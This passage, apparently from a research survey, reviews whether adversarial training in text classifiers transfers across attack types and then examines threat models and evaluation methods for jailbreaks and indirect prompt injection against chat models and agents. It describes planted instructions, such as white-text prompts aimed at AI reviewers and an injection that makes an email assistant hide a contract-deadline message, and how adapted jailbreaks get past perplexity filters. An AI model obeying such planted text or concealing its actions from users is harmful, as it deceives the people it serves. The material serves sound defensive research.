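Robustness can fail to carry over even from one set of misspellings to another. The same paper tests a defence that groups similarly spelled words and passes only the group to the classifier. Earlier researchers had tested it against attackers who obeyed five rules: change no word twice, leave first letters alone, leave last letters alone, skip words of fewer than four characters, and alter only lowercase English letters. Charmer succeeded 0.96% of the time under all five rules, 98.09% when Abad Rocamora and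 colleagues dropped only the rule about lowercase letters, and 88.93% when they dropped only the rule about first letters.

Chen and colleagues tested a defence designed for word substitution on their security datasets. This program, which other researchers had published in 2021, doesn't retrain the classifier. It looks for suspiciously rare words and tries to put more common ones in their place. That suits TextFooler, which tends to replace common words with rare ones, as Hauser and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues gave the program texts that had already fooled BERT and counted how many it repaired. These are the results for HSOL, the abusive tweets:

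| Attack | Success without the defence | Texts repaired | Estimated success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 85.0% | 2% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 17.0% | 47% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 0.9% | 85% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 12.8% | 63% |

The last column multiplies the success rate by the share of texts that the program failed to repair. The defence nearly eliminates TextFooler, already the weakest of the four attacks, but hardly affects the crude edits that Chen and colleagues attribute to real abusers. Misspelled words are also rare, but the program presumably has no synonyms to look up for them.

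The program also fails against BERT-Attack, which swaps whole words, probably because BERT suggests more common ones. On CGFake, a dataset of computer-generated reviews, it repaired fewer than 10% of the texts altered by each attack. So it protects against only some word swaps. These results are weak evidence about hardening a classifier by training, though, since a tool for undoing rare synonyms wouldn't be expected to correct spelling.

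### When misspellings are the unrealistic attack

Chen and colleagues regard misspellings as what real attackers do and synonym swaps as an academic exercise. By contrast, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) call synonym swaps "realistic" and character edits "unrealistic" in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They think synonym swaps satisfy the four constraints of Morris and colleagues (meaning, grammar, overlap and non-suspicion) and character edits don't. As a check, they ran a proofreading program on successful attacks. It filtered out 87.4% of the texts from DeepWordBug, which edits characters, and 7.31% of those from TextFooler, which swaps synonyms.

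That check shows what software can catch, which matters to an attacker whose target corrects spelling first. It doesn't show that readers accept the synonyms, and they often didn't in the later survey by Dyrmishi and two of the same co-authors. In the 2022 paper, "realistic" describes what the attack's rules are meant to achieve.

The experiment is useful whichever label one prefers. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one pass on ordinary text and four on altered text. They then measured its accuracy under two word-substitution attacks.

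| Dataset | Trained on | Unaltered | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary text only | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary text only | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| AG News | Ordinary text only | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
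| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings improved robustness to TextFooler 12% to 31% as much as training on TextFooler did. Against PWWS, the figure was 36% to 56%. Generating four times as many misspelled examples didn't close the gap. Training on TextFooler also helped against PWWS, so robustness carried over from one synonym attack to the other.

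This experiment tests transfer in the direction that is less useful for the security argument. A forum owner wants to know whether a classifier trained to resist synonym swaps also resists misspelled abuse, but the researchers didn't attack their TextFooler-trained models with DeepWordBug. Their results do count against the idea that training on crude edits also protects against word swaps.

This partial benefit conflicts with the result for Charmer, where training on character edits did not reduce TextFooler's success rate. One possible reason is that Charmer changed only one character per sentence during training, while DeepWordBug usually damages several words. A model trained on badly damaged sentences may rely less on any one word, which would also help against synonym swaps.

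Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the vector that DistilBERT computes for each text before choosing a label. DeepWordBug and TextFooler shifted this vector in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. But TextFooler's altered texts were more widely scattered, so many of them fell outside the region covered by training on DeepWordBug.

The paper also reports a case where training on unrealistic attacks worked. The researchers trained software to detect botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, from measurements of their traffic. They altered the training measurements so that they contradicted each other, which no real traffic could do. On one dataset, the detector's accuracy under a realistic attack rose from 0% to 100%, and its performance on ordinary traffic hardly changed. For malware detection, unrealistic training brought little or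 no benefit. Training on attacks that are impossible in practice can therefore protect against realistic ones, but this has to be tested in each case.

### Attacks that people wrote

Sinha and colleagues also tried to make the BERT model they had trained on the first round of human attacks in ANLI more robust. They added machine-made examples to its training data and measured accuracy on all three rounds, where guessing would score about 33%.

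| Added training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitations of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitations with label control | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Adding word swaps erased what the model had learned from the first round and had no clear effect on the later ones. Imitating human attackers helped in every round. In the simpler method of imitation, Sinha and colleagues trained a text generator on the first-round attacks to write a new statement from a passage and an intended answer. In the second, a small classifier also steers the generator towards words that fit that answer. The generated statements mostly recombine phrases. For example, the generator combined a statement about the growing population of Nassau County with one about the Crystal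 Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

When the generators imitated ordinary examples instead of attacks, accuracy stayed at or below about 34% in all rounds. The benefit therefore came from the human attacks, not simply from more text. About a thousand human attacks were enough for some improvement in later rounds, though the full set of 16,900 worked better. The hardened models did worse on the ordinary versions of the task.

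Bad labels may explain some of the harm from TextFooler, but not all of it. In ANLI, replacing one word can turn a statement that the passage implies into one that it contradicts, and when Sinha and colleagues checked 100 of TextFooler's examples, only 51% still had the correct label. But only 39% of the simpler imitations had the correct label, and they still helped.

The attack success rate was no better as a guide to choosing training material. Counting only examples with correct labels, TextFooler fooled the first-round model 98% of the time, compared with 87% and 88% for the two kinds of imitation. Yet training on TextFooler's examples was the most harmful option in the table.

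The choice of added data mattered much less on hate speech, the task closest to real moderation. In the last round, the model's chance of ranking a hateful post above a harmless one was 0.77 without added data, 0.76 with TextFooler, 0.77 with BERT-Attack and 0.79 with the better imitations. The last three figures each have an uncertainty of 0.01 or 0.02. Word swaps therefore brought no measurable benefit or harm, and imitating people brought at most a small gain.

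### Inserted text

Spammers also pad their messages, as in the phishing emails with invisible stories that Barracuda found. The nearest laboratory equivalent is in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), which studies models that give each text a score. Some of these models find or rank search results, and others, called reward models, rate a chatbot's answers during its training. The researchers hardened models against several attacks separately and tested every version on all of them. In one test, the attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the passage's score rose.

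The table gives results for the reranker, a model that reorders search results. Word swaps eventually succeeded more than 90% of the time however the model was trained, so the average number of search steps an attack needed is more informative than its success rate. A failed attack counts as 512 steps in this average.

| Training | Steps needed for word swaps | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|
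| Ordinary | 87.6 | 21.1% |
| On token swaps | 111 | 21.8% |
| On simple character and word edits | 115 | 23.0% |
| On inserted text | 82.5 | 0.20% |
| On a combination | 116 | 0.32% |

The word swaps in training used the reranker's own gradients, while those in the test came from a fill-in-the-blank model. Training on the gradient-based swaps made the fill-in-the-blank attack harder, so robustness again carried over between attacks that replace words. It didn't carry over to inserted text, and training on inserted text made word-swap attacks slightly easier.

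For reward models, by contrast, training on inserted text raised the number of steps needed for word swaps from 48.6 to 73.5, almost as much as training on token swaps did (76.2). Tamber and colleagues don't establish why. The combined training, which also included small shifts to the numbers that represent each word, gave the reranker broad protection and raised its average score on ordinary search tasks from 61.5 to 62.4. But the developer has to know in advance which kinds of attack to include.

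### Rewritten instructions

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides the best evidence that training on artificial, bounded changes can help against realistic attacks on text. Its detector checks documents before an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) reads them, and deletes sentences that look like instructions planted by an attacker.

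The researchers hardened the detector in two ways. In one, they shifted each number in the list that represents a malicious sentence, within a fixed bound, in the direction that most increased the detector's error. The shifted numbers may not correspond to any sentence. In the other, they had a language model paraphrase the malicious instructions. For the test, a different language model rewrote each instruction over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts against the defended agent.

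Hardening the detector with bounded shifts worked about as well as hardening it with paraphrases. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks, 8.0% of these attacks succeeded against the unhardened detector, and the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks when there was no attack. When altered examples had a weight of 1% in training, bounded shifts cut attack success to 4.2% and task completion to 49.4%. Paraphrases cut them to 3.8% and 50.5%.

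Stronger hardening disrupted ordinary tasks much more. On AgentDyn, which has longer and more complex tasks, a weight of 5% cut attack success from 8.6% to 2.9% with bounded shifts and 1.6% with paraphrases, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 7.0% and 3.3%, respectively. A detector that deletes nearly everything will stop nearly every attack, so low attack success alone is weak evidence of robustness.

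A fairer comparison is with an unhardened detector with a stricter threshold. On AgentDyn, the stricter threshold lowered attack success to 6.9%, and the agent completed 18.3% of its tasks. Training with bounded shifts at a weight of 1% gave the same attack success, but the agent completed 24.7%. The difference is only a few tasks, but it suggests that the training did not just make the detector delete more.

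Tamber and colleagues also trained models on small shifts to word representations, but for the reranker this reduced the success of inserted sentences only from 21.1% to 20.1%. The two results may be compatible, because rewording an instruction shifts its representation, and training on shifts in many directions can prepare a model for some of those changes. Inserting a sentence adds new words, an effect that training on shifts to existing words doesn't reproduce.

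If so, bounded training should help more against rewording than against padding. That would matter for certified training with interval bounds, which covers a region around each word's representation as well as the listed synonyms. None of these experiments used a network trained this way, so any benefit beyond what the certificates cover is still a guess.

### What a convincing transfer test needs

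Robustness mostly carries over between attacks that change a text in similar ways, such as TextFooler and PWWS. It carries over poorly from word swaps to misspellings, inserted sentences or statements that people write from scratch. Both patterns have exceptions, some of which could be due to differences in experimental design, so it is hard to predict from the type of attack alone whether robustness will carry over in a new case.

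In one of the better-designed studies, Salman and colleagues trained BERT on two attacks, character insertion and invisible characters, and held back seven others. They trained a second version on all the attacks, which shows roughly how much robustness was possible. On five of the held-back attacks, including word substitution, the first version came within 2.3 points of the second. On look-alike letters, it scored 79.7% and the second version scored 99.5%. The researchers conclude that robustness carries over within a class of similar attacks but not reliably beyond it.

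Their numbers support that conclusion less well than it seems. Before any hardening, BERT already scored between 94% and 97% on the five similar attacks, so it had little room to improve. On look-alike letters it had scored 41.3%, and the limited training closed about two thirds of the gap to the fully trained version. The supposed failure on look-alike letters is therefore arguably the clearest case of transfer in the experiment. A test can measure transfer only with attacks that do serious damage to the model before hardening.

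A robustness evaluation also needs several kinds of attack held out of training. Training on token swaps would have looked broadly useful if Tamber and colleagues had tested their reranker only on word swaps, and useless if they had tested it only on inserted sentences.

The models should also be equally accurate on ordinary text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared classifiers whose accuracy differed by more than eleven points, which makes it hard to separate the effects of hardening from the effects of using a generally worse model. Researchers can adjust the strength of the training or the detector's threshold until the accuracies match, or report the whole range of trade-offs, as Liu and colleagues do.

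Finally, a test of robustness needs an attacker who responds to the defence. Chen and colleagues collected texts that had fooled the undefended classifier, and Salman and colleagues reused messages they had altered before the hardening. An attacker facing the hardened system would look for different changes. The search also has to be thorough, because Tamber and colleagues found that weaker attacks made their models look more robust than they were.

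None of these studies ran such a test. For a forum's abuse filter, it could compare two classifiers that are equally accurate on ordinary posts, only one of which has been hardened against word swaps. People would try to get abuse past both in any wording they liked, while other readers checked that the posts were still abusive.

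## Threat models for chat models and AI agents

A spam filter gives one of two answers, and a test can check whether the answer is right. A chat model writes free text, and an AI agent can also send emails, change files or make payments. Someone attacking these systems wants them to produce particular text or take a particular action, which is a more specific goal than a wrong label.

Attackers target chat models and AI agents in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt meant to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them while working for an unsuspecting user. The difference matters for the dispute between Chen and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues because only the attacker in an indirect prompt injection may have a person to deceive.

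### Nobody to hide a jailbreak from

Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chat model both writes the prompt and reads the reply, so the prompt doesn't have to seem natural to anyone else and can be gibberish. The provider may screen prompts with software, which gives the attacker a reason to get past the software, just as someone posting a misspelled insult has a reason to get past a spell-checker.

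Attacks on chat models also have no original label to preserve. An image attack has to stay close to the original image because, as Rando and colleagues put it, replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A classifier that answers "dog" after the replacement is correct. There are answers a chat model should never give, whatever the prompt, so an attacker can change the prompt without limit.

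*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) defines a jailbreak as a rewritten request that still has the original intent and that the model answers. A judge, which may be a person or a program, compares the reply with the original request, so validity is checked on the model's output instead of the altered text.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, describes an attacker who wants harmful content with little effort, using prompts that work on many models. This attacker may see only the model's replies or may know its internals, but can't retrain it or write the beginning of its reply. Other researchers allow retraining. This makes sense for a chat model because an attacker who wants one dangerous answer doesn't care whether the rest of the model still works. It would make no sense for an image classifier,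 since the attacker could simply train it to be wrong.

A threat model this open can include attacks that produce harmful output but give the user no new information. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who types in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

### Who decides that an attack worked

In a word substitution attack, the classifier's label shows whether the attack caused a misclassification, and people then have to check the altered text. Judging the model's reply is the hard part of evaluating a jailbreak.

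Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three judges. The crudest looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model that follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a published method for rating how useful a reply is:

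z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, while s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the reply is. A reply counts as a success if z is above 0.5. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which is a success, but two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which is a failure.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by the refusal phrases, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the StrongREJECT instructions. It ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read 50 of the replies it produced from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but nothing useful either.

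Better judges still make mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared six automatic judges with their labels. The most accurate judge matched the labels 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful attacks. Another matched them 84% of the time and missed 42% of the successful attacks.

These errors can make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

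measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.3 for one model, the measured rate is 60%. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 for the other, it is 46%.

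The list of requests can be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier benchmark and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the category of political activities, they thought that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, so answering the other nine may not be a failure.

### Counting attempts

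Most jailbreak studies count a request as a success if any of several replies passes the judge. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, this is 1% for a single attempt and about 60% for 90.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack had 392 replies per request to choose from and the older one had only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of success, so the comparison can't show which attack is better. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when both had at most five replies. That change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the limit on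 replies may not explain the whole reversal.

The simplest baseline for a jailbreak is to send the unaltered request as many times as the jailbreak is tried. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request to one model 100 times, the StrongREJECT judge rated at least one response a success for half of the requests. A jailbreak that succeeds on half of the requests when given 100 attempts at each may therefore have added nothing.

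To prevent such mismatches, Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a threat model for jailbreaks specify three things, (s, 𝒟, 𝒞), where s is an exact criterion for success, 𝒟 is the distribution of requests that matter, from which a test takes a sample, and 𝒞 is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it accurately for both.

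### When the attacker has to hide again

An attacker who plants instructions in a document may need to hide them from human readers. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about manuscripts that manipulate automated reviewers, describes an attacker who writes a document and wants to influence the model's output without human readers noticing. This attacker can change the file freely before uploading it but has no access to the model or its operator's instructions. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for such documents, reports that many academic papers have contained prompts hidden in white text.

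As with the invisible filler in phishing emails, hidden text of any length can leave the visible page unchanged. The author needs to hide it because openly telling a reviewer to praise the manuscript would be embarrassing.

The need for stealth also depends on whether a person sees the text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, notes that an attacker only has to put instructions where the system reads them and the user doesn't. If an agent browses the web unsupervised, the instructions may work even in plainly visible text.

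| | Word substitution | Jailbreak | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A text drawn from a test set | A forbidden request | A document the attacker can edit |
| Limit on the wording | Listed or similar words | Usually none | Usually none |
| Person who might notice | A reader of the altered text | Nobody, before the model replies | The user or a reader of the document |
| Success | A wrong label | A harmful and useful answer | An action or answer the user didn't want |

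The user may also find out about an attack from the agent's own report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack had to be concealed from the user to count as successful. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the summary mentions anything odd, the user can still repair the damage.

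In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. First, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. Then a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since superseded both.

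The results also show roughly how much the concealment rule lowered the success rates. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the second judge, which gives the 8.5% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions passed. Without the rule, the success rate would have been about twice as high for Gemini and four times as high for Claude, and perhaps higher, because participants could have written their attacks differently. Nobody tested whether real users would have noticed what the language model detected.

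Whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario matters even more. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. The per-attempt rate suits an attacker with one chance, while the per-scenario rate is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying could achieve.

Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause, information that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That bound holds for attackers who are as skilled as the participants but have less information, though a more skilled attacker could exceed it.

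Evidence from outside such competitions is thin. Google searched an archive of billions of web pages for known kinds of planted instructions. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most came from individual website owners who seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. The search would have missed unfamiliar kinds of attack, and it didn't cover private email.

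### The case for smaller problems

Two position papers from early 2025 extended the argument about bounded sets to language models. One is the paper by Rando and colleagues, retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for its 2026 conference version. They argue that their general case for precisely defined problems is even stronger for chat models, because most of what made the old problems manageable no longer applies.

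Language models had no strong automatic attack when Rando and colleagues wrote. For image classifiers, programs that followed the model's gradients reliably found worse inputs than people did, but people still found the worst inputs for language models. Chat models also lack a simple test of whether a defence has ruined the model. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, and no single accuracy figure measures that loss of usefulness. Defences can also score well by resembling the program that scores the attacks. If a filter on the model's output works much like that program, it will block the replies the program would count as successful attacks and miss the ones it would overlook.

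Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached similar conclusions independently. They start from the general definition of robustness that earlier research used:

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

C(x) is the set of allowed perturbations of an input x, and d measures how much two outputs of the model f differ. For a chat model, researchers usually put no limit on C(x) and have no agreed way to calculate d.

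Schwinn and colleagues point out that evaluations of language models lack a useful check that exists for image classifiers. An attacker who is allowed to replace the entire image can always fool a classifier, so if an unlimited attack fails, the evaluation is broken. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even without limits, and the failure may only mean that the search was weak.

One proposal is to make the attacker's goal easier to measure. Researchers could test whether a model can be made to use slurs, which software can detect much more easily than harm in general. They could also train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a certain hidden input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, and anyone could check whether a search had found it. Both tests are repeatable, but the secret-key test measures how well a search program works and gives little evidence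 about whether people can get dangerous answers from a real product.

Both papers include arguments against their own positions. Rando and colleagues note that researchers could have defined toy problems for language models, such as limited changes to a sentence, but mostly chose to study unlimited attackers because real attackers have no such limits. Schwinn and colleagues worry about a "reality gap" between tests and real use. Image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes failed when the colours changed, and people have got past the safeguards of chat models with simple rewordings that automatic attacks had not found. Real products also surround the model with filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

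### A limit on added tokens

Some researchers have nevertheless put bounds on the prompt. The simplest fixes the length of what the attacker may add. If P is a harmful request and α is a string of tokens attached to its end, the perturbation set is

{ P + α : |α| ≤ d }

If an attacker can append up to d tokens to a harmful request, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 20 give about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes a defence, Erase-and-Check, that still allows a proof covering all of them. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on every version with 1 to d tokens deleted from the end. If the attacker added five tokens, the version with five deletions is the original request, so the defence catches the altered request whenever the filter would have caught the original. Erase-and-Check's designers reported certified accuracies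 of 92% and 99% with two different filters.

The proof doesn't apply if a prompt has no separate adversarial text to delete. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, all in ordinary prose with the harmful purpose spread through the text. The success rate on these prompts was the same however many tokens the defence erased.

### A limit on improbability

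A second kind of bound restricts how strange the prompt may look. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Text that the model finds easy to predict has low perplexity.

Boreiko and colleagues replace the language model with a table of word-piece pairs counted in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of a token w after a token v is simply

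P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

where C counts occurrences, with one added to every pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The program slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the seventh root of the product of their values of 1/P. A prompt is allowed if every window stays below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

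The limit allows an odd phrase but not several close together. Suppose six of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand, and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion. The perplexity is about 7,200, which is within the limit. If two of the seven pairs have a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 52,000, and the prompt is outside the set.

The table is the same whichever chat model is under attack, so results for different models are comparable. It is also quick to consult and shows which pair made a prompt fail the filter. Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. The two attacks that usually produce gibberish almost never succeeded when the filter was on. But when the researchers adapted the attacks to stay below the filter's limit, the stronger of the two succeeded 82% of the time on average,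 compared with 89% without a limit. Three attacks designed to produce fluent text succeeded only 10% to 19% of the time. Testing only the unadapted attacks would have made the filter look like a nearly complete defence.

A tighter limit gives more protection but rejects more ordinary text. With a limit that would reject 5% of ordinary text, the strongest attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time on one model. Even the looser limit describes natural language poorly outside English. It rejected 0.3% of the original English requests, 29.0% of their German translations and 68.7% of the Finnish ones.

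In Pratap and colleagues' audit, a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records. This result follows partly from how they define the attacks they study, as fluent text of ordinary perplexity with no removable part. Their finding that such prompts were easy to find in public is stronger evidence. Attackers have no reason to keep perplexity low or additions short unless the provider enforces those limits.

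### A ball in embedding space

The third bound ignores words altogether. An attack may move a token's embedding, the vector that represents it, by a limited distance:

{ e′ : ‖e′ − e‖₂ ≤ ε }

Here e is the original embedding, e′ is the altered one, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. Tamber and colleagues used this bound to train models that score texts. It is convenient because gradient-based search can quickly find a bad point inside the ball.

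In the invented example from interval bound propagation, "good" was at (2, 1), while "great" at (3, 2) and "fine" at (1, 0) were each about 1.41 away from it. A ball of radius 1 around "good" contains infinitely many points but no other word, while a ball of radius 1.5 includes both. Whether the ball contains a realistic attack depends on where the words happen to lie.

Liu and colleagues call the bound "a clearly unrealistic constraint in text", even though training on such shifts improved their detector for planted instructions. Schwinn and colleagues regard attacks on a model's internal numbers mainly as a development tool, because outsiders don't have the access to commercial models that these attacks require.

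### Leaving the wording free

Benchmarks from 2026 mostly limit how the attacker interacts with the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an attacker who sends one prompt, sees one reply and can't adapt. It tests each hazardous request with and without a jailbreak, so the difference measures what the jailbreak adds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also limits attackers to a single prompt and gives competing techniques the same number of queries. Both allow any wording. Limiting the interaction makes comparisons fairer, but neither benchmark covers an attacker who works towards an answer over a long conversation.

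Another option is to specify the outcome that counts as a successful attack and let the attacker write anything. In prompt injection, the designer of a test can name a forbidden action in advance, such as a payment to a certain account, and software can check whether the agent took it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, similarly describes prompt injection as an injected task that replaces the intended one. Tamber and colleagues make a related argument for models that score texts, where an irrelevant passage that outranks a relevant one is a failure by definition.

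This gives up less realism than a limit on words does, but the results are still hard to repeat. When Dziemian and colleagues resent successful attacks to the same models, many failed, because a model's replies vary between runs. Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date, so the organisers plan new rounds with new scenarios. Like the earlier tests with recruited attackers, an open-ended test produces no certificate.
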